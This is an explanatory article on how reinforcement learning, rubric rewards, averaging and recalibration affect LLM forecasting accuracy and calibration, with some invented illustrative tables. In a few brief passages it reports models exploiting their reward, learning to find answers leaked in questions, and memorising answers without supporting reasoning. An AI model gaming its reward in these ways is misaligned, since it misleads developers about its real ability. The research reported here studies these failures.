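Training changes the model and not just its instructions. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained OpenForecaster, a version of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, on about 52,000 short-answer questions that other models had written from news articles. They used reinforcement learning, which repeats four steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at a question. In each, it writes a reasoning trace, an answer and the probability that the answer is right.
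2. Another model checks each answer against the known outcome.
3. A formula turns the result and the stated probability into a reward.
4. The training algorithm makes the text of an attempt more likely if its reward is above the group's average, and less likely if it is below.

The table applies OpenForecaster's formula to four invented attempts at one of the questions: who would be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by July 17, 2025. The correct answer was Yulia Svyrydenko.

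| Reasoning trace | Answer and probability | Reward | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Svyrydenko, 70% | 1.91 | +1.02 |
| Hasty | Svyrydenko, 90% | 1.99 | +1.10 |
| Careful | Someone else, 50% | −0.25 | −1.14 |
| Hasty | Someone else, 30% | −0.09 | −0.98 |

The formula ignores the trace, so on this question training reinforces the hasty guess at the right answer most and the careful argument for the wrong one least. Over thousands of questions, training will still favour careful reasoning if it earns higher rewards on average, but it will also favour any shortcut that does the same. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues' pipeline first selected contained their own answers. Training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to look for the answer in the question.

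### Rewarding honest confidence

The simplest reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It gives the model no reason to state its confidence honestly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from MIT, adds a Brier term in a method called RLCR:

reward = *o* − (*p* − *o*)²

where *o* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *p* is the stated probability. If *q* is the answer's real chance of being right, the expected reward is *q*² − (*p* − *q*)². The model therefore does best by choosing the likeliest answer and reporting its real chance. The paper found that ordinary reinforcement learning worsens calibration, while RLCR improves it and keeps accuracy high. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the idea by also using the confidence that a model expresses about its reasoning.

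Chandak and colleagues found that this reward gives a model little reason to guess on hard questions. An answer with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of only 0.01, and their model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. They therefore counted correctness twice, which raises the expected reward for the same guess to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. Accuracy improved further, and the Brier score was equally good. Rewarding accuracy alone made the model so overconfident that it would have scored better by always stating zero confidence.

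After training, the 8-billion-parameter OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than the much larger gpt-oss-120b on 302 later questions. The same training raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 25 percentage points. OpenForecaster's calibration also improved on general knowledge and science tests.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single reward for accuracy and confidence makes the two goals conflict. High confidence tends to accompany right answers, so training for right answers also encourages high confidence, even in a model that is already overconfident. When Ma, Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for correctness alone, its average confidence on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 0.88 to over 0.98, and its overconfidence increased.

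The training method DCPO rewards the words of the reasoning separately from the words that state the confidence, so neither reward affects the other part. It trains the confidence partly towards the share of attempts at the problem that were right, which is 75% if six of eight succeed. On five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO raised average accuracy by 11.8%, about as much as training for correctness alone, and reduced expected calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128. Its accuracy was 4.3% higher than RLCR's.

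The group average would work less well for forecasting. In mathematics, the uncertainty comes from the model's own mistakes, and repeated attempts show how often it makes them. A future event has only one outcome, and every attempt is scored against it. If an event has a 60% chance of happening and the model says yes in all eight attempts, the answers will be either all right or all wrong, so averaging them removes none of the outcome noise.

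### How outcome training affects the reasoning

Training on outcomes can improve some aspects of reasoning without rewarding them directly. Chandak and colleagues found that OpenForecaster's long-term forecasts became more consistent after this training, by 44% on checks based on betting profits and 19% on another set of measures.

Reinforcement learning alone can also damage the written reasoning. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained a model to predict which of two research ideas would work better. Early attempts using only reinforcement learning produced incomplete reasoning traces and models that exploited the reward. The researchers solved this by first training the model on examples of complete reasoning.

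Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found a similar problem in mathematics. They trained several models on just eight problems each. A Llama model reached nearly its maximum reward within 55 training steps but gained only 11 percentage points on a standard test. A Qwen model with more mathematical pretraining took about 300 steps and gained 30 points. An LLM judge found that Llama's reasoning supported its correct answers much less often, so Llama had apparently memorised many of them. Rahman and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean that the reasoning supports the answer, which is closer to alignment.

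Training the Llama model on worked reasoning made later reinforcement learning much more effective, while training it on final solutions to the same problems mostly did not. Forecasters may need similar preparation, because forecasts based on bad arguments often earn rewards by chance. The parallel is loose, because the incorrect rewards in the tests went to the model's most common mistakes, whereas chance in real events doesn't favour a model's mistakes in this way.

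Neither study compares the rationales of the same event forecaster before and after outcome training. But earlier evidence suggests that written reasoning may have little effect on the answers of a model trained for forecasting, since Sarfati and colleagues' model often gave the same answer when they made it skip its reasoning.

### Rewarding the reasoning

A developer can instead reward good reasoning directly, without waiting for outcomes. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* with DeepForecaster, an agent built on a Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters. The agent researches a question in stages. After each stage it writes a summary of its evidence, current probability and remaining questions, then clears everything else from its working memory.

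An LLM judge without access to the outcome scores each stage on five dimensions: search, evidence, inference, probability and the accuracy of the summary. Each dimension has three criteria, each scored from 0 to 2. The reward is the average score, scaled from 0 to 1, but a serious violation such as an invented fact lowers it to −1. For probability, the judge checks whether each number has a defensible basis and whether changes reflect the evidence, so the training rewards alignment between the probabilities and the evidence as well as reasoning quality.

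Chai and colleagues argue that whether a forecast was right is a poor guide to the quality of its reasoning. They checked 150 runs by frontier agents on 30 Polymarket questions and found that runs with reasoning errors picked the right outcome about as often as those without. But if half the runs contained errors and about 75% were right, the comparison could reliably detect only accuracy gaps of about 20 percentage points or more, even if all the runs were independent. Runs on the same question share an outcome, so the smallest gap it could reliably detect is larger than that.

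They also prove that a rubric can provide the same training signal as outcomes, on average, with less noise, if its score matches the expected outcome reward. The main uncertainty about this kind of training is whether rubrics meet that condition, because a rubric that gives credit for polish will train the model to write polished reasoning.

The table shows Brier scores on 229 ForecastBench questions and 126 from Polymarket. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning algorithms. The Polymarket scores in the last two rows are calculated from the published gaps between them and the market's score of 0.134.

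| Version | ForecastBench | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| With summaries, no training | – | 0.193 |
| With summaries, trained on example runs | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| The same, then rubric training with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| The same, then rubric training with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| No summaries, rubric training with PPO | 0.197 | 0.238 |
| No summaries, rubric training with GRPO | 0.179 | 0.162 |

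Rubric training improved the best version's ForecastBench score from 0.192 to 0.151. This gain is large enough that, by the δ/√*N* rule, it would be convincing even if the two versions' forecasts typically differed by as much as 0.25. On Polymarket, most of the improvement came before the rubric was used, and the last step, from 0.162 to 0.147, could be due to chance. On a third benchmark, FutureX, PPO left the share of exactly right answers unchanged at 81.1%.

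The results also depend heavily on the set-up. With the same rubric but no summaries, PPO barely changed the ForecastBench score and made the Polymarket score worse. In that set-up, the judge gave one score to a whole run, which may have been too vague to show the model what to improve. These results make it plausible that rewarding the reasoning can improve forecasts, but they don't show that it does so reliably. The main results don't include rubric scores before and after training, so it is unclear how much the reasoning improved.

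### Better reasoning or more of it

Most of these interventions also make a model write or search more. A longer trace gives the model more chances to recall relevant facts and more computation before it produces a forecast. Either could improve the forecast even if the argument gets no better.

Ye and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model to imitate the research of a larger one, and its Brier score on later events improved from 0.924 to 0.749. But it also went from 1.4 to 3.7 tool calls per forecast, mostly to find and read news. Access to research tools alone improved the scores of the 12 models in their main test by about 0.10 to 0.20, so the extra research could account for much of the small model's gain.

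Lower confidence may also account for some of the improvement. Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.771, which is better than the small model's score before training and only slightly worse than its score afterwards. Even before training, the model picked the right outcome 35% of the time, compared with 23% for guessing, so it had useful information, but it scored poorly because it was far too confident.

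On FutureX questions, rubric training with PPO lengthened DeepForecaster's reasoning from about 32,700 to 38,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per run. The published averages imply about 15 rounds of tool use both before and after training, so more searching probably doesn't explain its gains. Longer reasoning alone probably doesn't explain them either, because GRPO produced even longer reasoning, about 41,200 tokens, but worse Brier scores.

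Extra computation often achieves little by itself. The copies of a single model did not benefit from deliberating, and raising GPT-5's effort from minimal to high improved its Brier score on Prophet Arena by only 0.004. It is harder to rule out that forecasts improve because of additional facts rather than better reasoning. To test this, an experimenter could give a model the same facts in two rationales of equal length, one that weighs them well and one that weighs them badly, and compare the forecasts. Training experiments could include a control model that receives the same rubric scores in shuffled order, so that its rewards are equally large but don't favor any particular kind of reasoning.

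*StartLux-Decision* (2026) builds part of this comparison into the reward by rewarding a model for how much its reasoning improves the score of its probability, minus a penalty for length. If a forecast moves from 50% to 70% and the event happens, the squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.09, a gain of 0.16 before the penalty. A model that would have forecast 70% anyway gains nothing by writing a justification. However, the reward doesn't distinguish a better argument from a newly recalled fact, since both can improve the probability by the same amount.

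## Turning reasoning into a probability in a forecasting agent

A developer can also improve a forecasting agent without changing how it reasons, by redesigning the step that turns its evidence and arguments into a probability. The developer can test this step separately. It usually involves elicitation (getting a probability from the model), aggregation (combining the probabilities from several runs) and recalibration (adjusting the result to correct a systematic bias).

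### Asking for the number

Yang and colleagues compared several elicitation methods on 100 Prophet Arena events. The table gives the Brier score and then the expected calibration error.

| Model | Asked for a probability | Averaged with the reversed question | Share of yes in ten answers | Same, weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.165 / 0.020 | 0.158 / 0.023 | 0.239 / 0.071 | 0.181 / 0.046 |
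| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.166 / 0.036 | 0.164 / 0.031 | 0.231 / 0.110 | 0.201 / 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.173 / 0.046 | 0.165 / 0.028 | 0.241 / 0.071 | 0.189 / 0.050 |
| Grok 4 | 0.186 / 0.117 | 0.180 / 0.101 | 0.238 / 0.115 | 0.205 / 0.091 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.196 / 0.153 | 0.203 / 0.140 | 0.267 / 0.129 | 0.214 / 0.125 |

Asking ten times for a yes or no and using the share of yes answers as the forecast gave every model a much worse Brier score than asking for a probability. That share measures how often the model reaches the same verdict, not how likely the event is. A model that assigns an event a 70% chance should answer yes all ten times, which produces a forecast of 100%. Weighting each answer by the model's stated confidence recovered much of the loss.

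The reversed question asks for the chance of a no. If a model gives 64% for yes and 46% for no, the second answer implies 54% for yes, and the average is 59%. Averaging cancels any tendency to favour whichever outcome the question names. It improved calibration for every model except GPT-5, which had little calibration error to remove, and improved the Brier score for every model except Llama 4 Scout. With only 100 events, most of these changes are small enough to be due to chance.

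A developer can also have the agent keep a running estimate. Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built an agent that, after every search, writes down a probability, the main evidence on each side and the open questions. On 400 ForecastBench questions, keeping this record raised the score on the benchmark's 100-point scale by 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 with Gemini 3 Flash, but made no clear difference with GPT-5.4. It also made the two Gemini models' forecasts on market questions vary much less between runs.

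### Combining several runs

Separate runs of the same agent can still produce very different forecasts. Kevin Murphy describes five runs on whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The forecasts averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Only one run took into account that the site uses static map images, which someone has to edit by hand. That run lowered its probability from 65% to 28% when it submitted its forecast, without any new search. The site did not display the name by the deadline.

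The average scored 0.32 on that question and the sceptical run 0.08, but nobody could have known beforehand which run to trust. Averaging is the safer policy because, on any question,

average squared error of the runs = squared error of their average + variance of the runs

so the average always does at least as well as a randomly chosen run can be expected to do. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, measured the gain for an agent built at Bridgewater. On 498 ForecastBench questions, a single run scored 0.1182 and the average of ten scored 0.1140. By the formula, the runs typically varied by about 7 percentage points, and an unlimited number of them would improve the score by only another 0.0005.

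Having a model read and combine all ten forecasts worked less well, scoring 0.1168, and having it pick the best one scored 0.1191. Alur and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to outlying opinions. They got a better result, 0.1125, from a supervisor that identified disagreements between the runs and searched for information to settle them. The agent used the supervisor's number only when the supervisor was highly confident, and otherwise kept the average. Discarding the runs with the weakest rationales before combining the rest would probably add little, since this kind of screening barely improved the median of human forecasts.

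### Recalibration

Alur and colleagues found that even the averages were too close to 50%, so they pushed them outward with a formula called Platt scaling:

*p*′ = σ(*a* · logit *p* + *b*)

Here logit *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds, and σ turns log-odds back into a probability. With *b* at zero, the formula raises the odds to the power *a*. If *a* is 1.5, a forecast of 0.90 has odds of 9, which become 27, or a probability of 0.96. A forecast of 0.70 becomes 0.78, and 0.50 does not change. Values of *a* below 1 pull forecasts towards 0.50. Changing *b* moves all forecasts in the same direction. A *b* of −0.4 multiplies the odds by 0.67 and turns 0.50 into 0.40.

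A developer fits *a* and *b* to the system's forecasts on resolved questions by finding the values that make the actual outcomes most probable under the adjusted forecasts. If events given 70% happened 78% of the time and events given 90% happened 96% of the time, *a* would be about 1.5 and *b* would be near zero.

The table shows how the source of the parameters affected the result.

| Adjustment | Brier score |
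|---|---|
| None | 0.1140 |
| *a* fixed at √3 (about 1.73), a value from earlier theoretical work | 0.1076 |
| Fitted on the other questions in the same benchmark | 0.1071 |
| Fitted on a different set of questions | 0.1104 |

Parameters fitted on different questions gave only about half the improvement. Alur and colleagues also report a score of 0.1076 for the complete system with its supervisor, so it is unclear how much the supervisor adds once the formula has been applied.

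Alur and colleagues suspect that models hedge because developers train them on human feedback. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the median forecasts of superforecasters also scored best with an *a* of about 1.72. Combining forecasts can also produce a probability that is too close to 50%. If each forecaster has found different evidence for a yes, the combined evidence supports a higher probability than the average of their forecasts.

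Other systems need the opposite correction. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket and found their forecasts overconfident. Applying an *a* of √3 to an overconfident model would make it more overconfident. Overconfidence may also depend on the horizon. Chen and colleagues reduced it by 13 percentage points on questions resolving in a week and by 23 on questions resolving in two months, so a single *a* could be too strong for some questions and too weak for others.

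The prompts in Forecast-Dojo, by Ye and colleagues, and in *AlphaBet* (2026) warn the model that overconfidence and reflexive hedging will lower its score. But Alur and colleagues found that simple prompt changes did little to reduce hedging.

Dai and colleagues replaced the formula with a small language model, the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator. It takes the question and the original forecast and estimates a distribution over possible probabilities. The mean is the corrected forecast, and the spread measures its uncertainty. They trained the calibrator on 7,824 resolved questions, using both the outcomes and the distribution of human forecasts or market prices. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.

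| Method | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 0.146 | 0.104 |
| Average of three runs | 0.143 | 0.100 |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.034 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.125 | 0.027 |

Platt scaling alone gave about four-fifths of the improvement. A version of the calibrator given only the question, without Claude's forecast, scored 0.140, better than Claude's own score. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning how often such questions resolve yes.

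That kind of knowledge can mislead on new questions. Suppose a model gives 40% on questions of which only 20% resolve yes. The fitted *b* will be about −1, which lowers every forecast. If 40% of the next set resolve yes, the original forecasts were right and the adjustment makes them too low. Dai and colleagues found a similar failure on 3,208 questions from another market, Kalshi. Platt scaling had reduced the calibration error of Qwen3-32B from 0.111 to 0.079 on the original test questions, but on Kalshi it raised the error from 0.097 to 0.148. The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator still helped there, reducing the error to 0.059.

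Kevin Murphy found no clear overall gain from recalibrating Gemini 3.1 Pro, although preliminary tests had shown small gains for a weaker model. The formula also can't correct a forecast that is on the wrong side of 50%. If an event is more likely than not to happen and the agent gives it 40%, setting *a* to 1.5 lowers the forecast to 35%.

Dai and colleagues also gave their calibrator the original model's rationale. This changed the Brier score from 0.126 to 0.125 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.136 to 0.137 for Llama 3.3 70B, so the rationale made almost no difference. The calibrator has only a billion parameters and may be too small to use the rationale well. Explanations did help a model revise forecasts in the experiment by researchers at MIT and Bridgewater, but that model could compare several explanations for each forecast.

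### An accurate number or an explainable one

Averaging and recalibration can improve the Brier score but produce a final probability that none of the rationales supports. In the WorldAtlas example, no run's reasoning led to the 57% average. Consistency repair has the same problem, as do probes, which bypass the text.

Alur and colleagues publish two rationales as examples of hedging, and these show that recalibration can either weaken or strengthen the link between a probability and the written rationale. In the first, the model considered whether a corporate bond index would rise over a month. It cited a base rate of 61%, started from 62% and settled on 60% after listing some risks. With *a* = √3, the formula raises this to 67%, which nothing in the rationale supports, though the index did rise.

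In the second, the model estimated a 0.13% chance per week that someone would break a swimming record, or about 0.6% over the month. But it gave the record only a 97% chance of surviving, to allow for unknowns. The formula raises this to 99.8%, which is closer to the model's own calculation. The Paris Olympics fell within that month, however, so some of the extra caution was reasonable.

Some users need only an accurate probability. In automated trading on thousands of forecasts, every small improvement in the Brier score is useful, and the rationales go unread. But a minister deciding whether to prepare for a strike needs to know which facts the forecast depends on and how much it should change if one of them changes. A slightly less accurate probability that follows from its stated reasons may be more useful to the minister.

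A probability is easier to check when it is calculated from separately judged pieces of evidence. In Chen and colleagues' method, the agent can leave out any item, repeat the calculation and report how much the forecast changes. The forecast's accuracy depends on how the calculation is set up. Removing the starting base rate worsened the Brier score from 0.206 to 0.281, which is worse than the ordinary method's 0.269. Removing the step that groups items from the same source raised the calibration error from 0.088 to 0.158, probably because the calculation then counted some reports more than once.

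A similar calculation did much worse in Kevin Murphy's test on 80 questions. A model rated from 0 to 10 how typical each set of search results would be if the answer were yes, and again if it were no. A formula then used the ratings to update the odds. The best version had a Brier score of about 0.117, worse than the 0.088 for the probability that the agent wrote itself, even though Murphy chose the strength of the formula's updates on the same questions. A probability calculated this way can be checked, but it may be much less accurate if the model is bad at judging evidence piece by piece.

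An agent can avoid much of the conflict by publishing both numbers and the adjustment between them. For the bond index, it could report that its argument supports 60%, that its past forecasts have been too cautious, and that its final forecast is 67%. The final number would then count as aligned. The stated reason has to be true, so an agent that uses √3 because of a theoretical result shouldn't attribute the adjustment to its own record.

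Showing the adjustment also helps readers update the forecast. Suppose a reader learns something that doubles the odds of a rise. If the formula corrects the agent's caution and the reader has weighed the news properly, the reader should double the odds of the adjusted forecast, which gives 80%. Doubling the odds of the original 60% and then applying the formula would give 87%, because the formula would also exaggerate the effect of the news.

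Disclosure is harder when the probability is produced in many steps. The agent in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) averages the log-odds of three estimates, made from outside, inside and contrarian views. Another model call generates a criticism of the average, and a final call uses both to produce the probability. An agent like this would have to publish the estimates, the average and the reason for the last change. With ten independent runs, a practical summary would give the range of their forecasts and the main point of disagreement, such as whether the maps on WorldAtlas are static.

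### Finding the faulty step

A developer can use the Brier score to judge how well an agent forecasts (lower is better), but not to tell whether a poor score comes from the search, the argument or the conversion of the argument into a probability. Four tests on the same questions can help separate these causes.

1. Score every number the agent produces, including single runs, averages and recalibrated forecasts, and compare them with another agent's forecasts. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares pairs of models by taking the difference in their Brier scores on each question that both answered. It estimates the margin of error by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the sample of questions many times. Calibration should be measured on the same questions.
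2. Have several readers estimate *r* with *p* hidden, measure the gap |*p* − *r*|, and score *r* against the outcomes.
3. Remove the evidence that the rationale relies on most and run the agent again, with some unchanged runs as a baseline. Then replace the agent's evidence with a better collection from the same date.
4. Ask related questions separately and check that the answers fit together.

Suppose an invented agent gets these results on 600 yes/no questions. Typical gaps are root mean squares.

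| Measurement | Reported *p* | Text-implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (comparison agent: 0.150) | 0.190 | 0.160 |
| Brier score with better evidence | 0.180 | 0.150 |
| Average move when the main evidence is removed | 15 points | 15 points |
| Typical error in the sum for an event and its opposite | 26 points | 8 points |

The typical gap between *p* and *r* is 17.3 points, and the average signed gap is zero.

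The agent's arguments are much better than its numbers. Readers who saw only the rationales would have scored 0.160, which is 0.030 better than the agent. By the δ/√*N* rule, chance would produce a difference of less than about 0.007, so the 0.030 difference is convincing. That difference is also about equal to the square of the typical gap (0.173² ≈ 0.030), so the interaction term is about zero and the agent's departures from its text only add noise.

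The other tests support this diagnosis. The agent uses its evidence, because removing the main item changes its stated probability as much as it changes the text. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite are far less consistent with each other than its rationales are, as one would expect if the last step adds a random error each time. Better evidence improves both scores by 0.010, so search accounts for a smaller part of the problem. With that evidence, the probabilities implied by the text score as well as the comparison agent's, so there is little reason to think the arguments are at fault.

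Different faults would produce different patterns.

| Fault | *p* and *r* | Effect of better evidence | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Close together, with similarly poor scores | Both scores improve a lot. | See whether the agent missed articles that were available at the time. |
| Argument | Close together, with similarly poor scores | Little improvement | Give the same evidence to a stronger model and see whether its *r* scores better. |
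| Conversion | Far apart, with a better score for *r* | The difference between the scores remains. | Repeat only the last step with the same rationale. |

The signed gap helps the developer choose a repair. If *p* were regularly closer to 50% than *r*, recalibration could correct most of the difference. In this example the errors are random, so the developer can't use a fixed formula to identify which forecasts are too high and which are too low. If the errors are independent, having the agent convert each rationale ten times and averaging the results would reduce the noise from 0.030 to 0.003 and the Brier score to about 0.163. Improving the search could then bring the score close to 0.150. The developer should confirm both gains on new questions, since repairs chosen on these 600 may partly fit chance outcomes.
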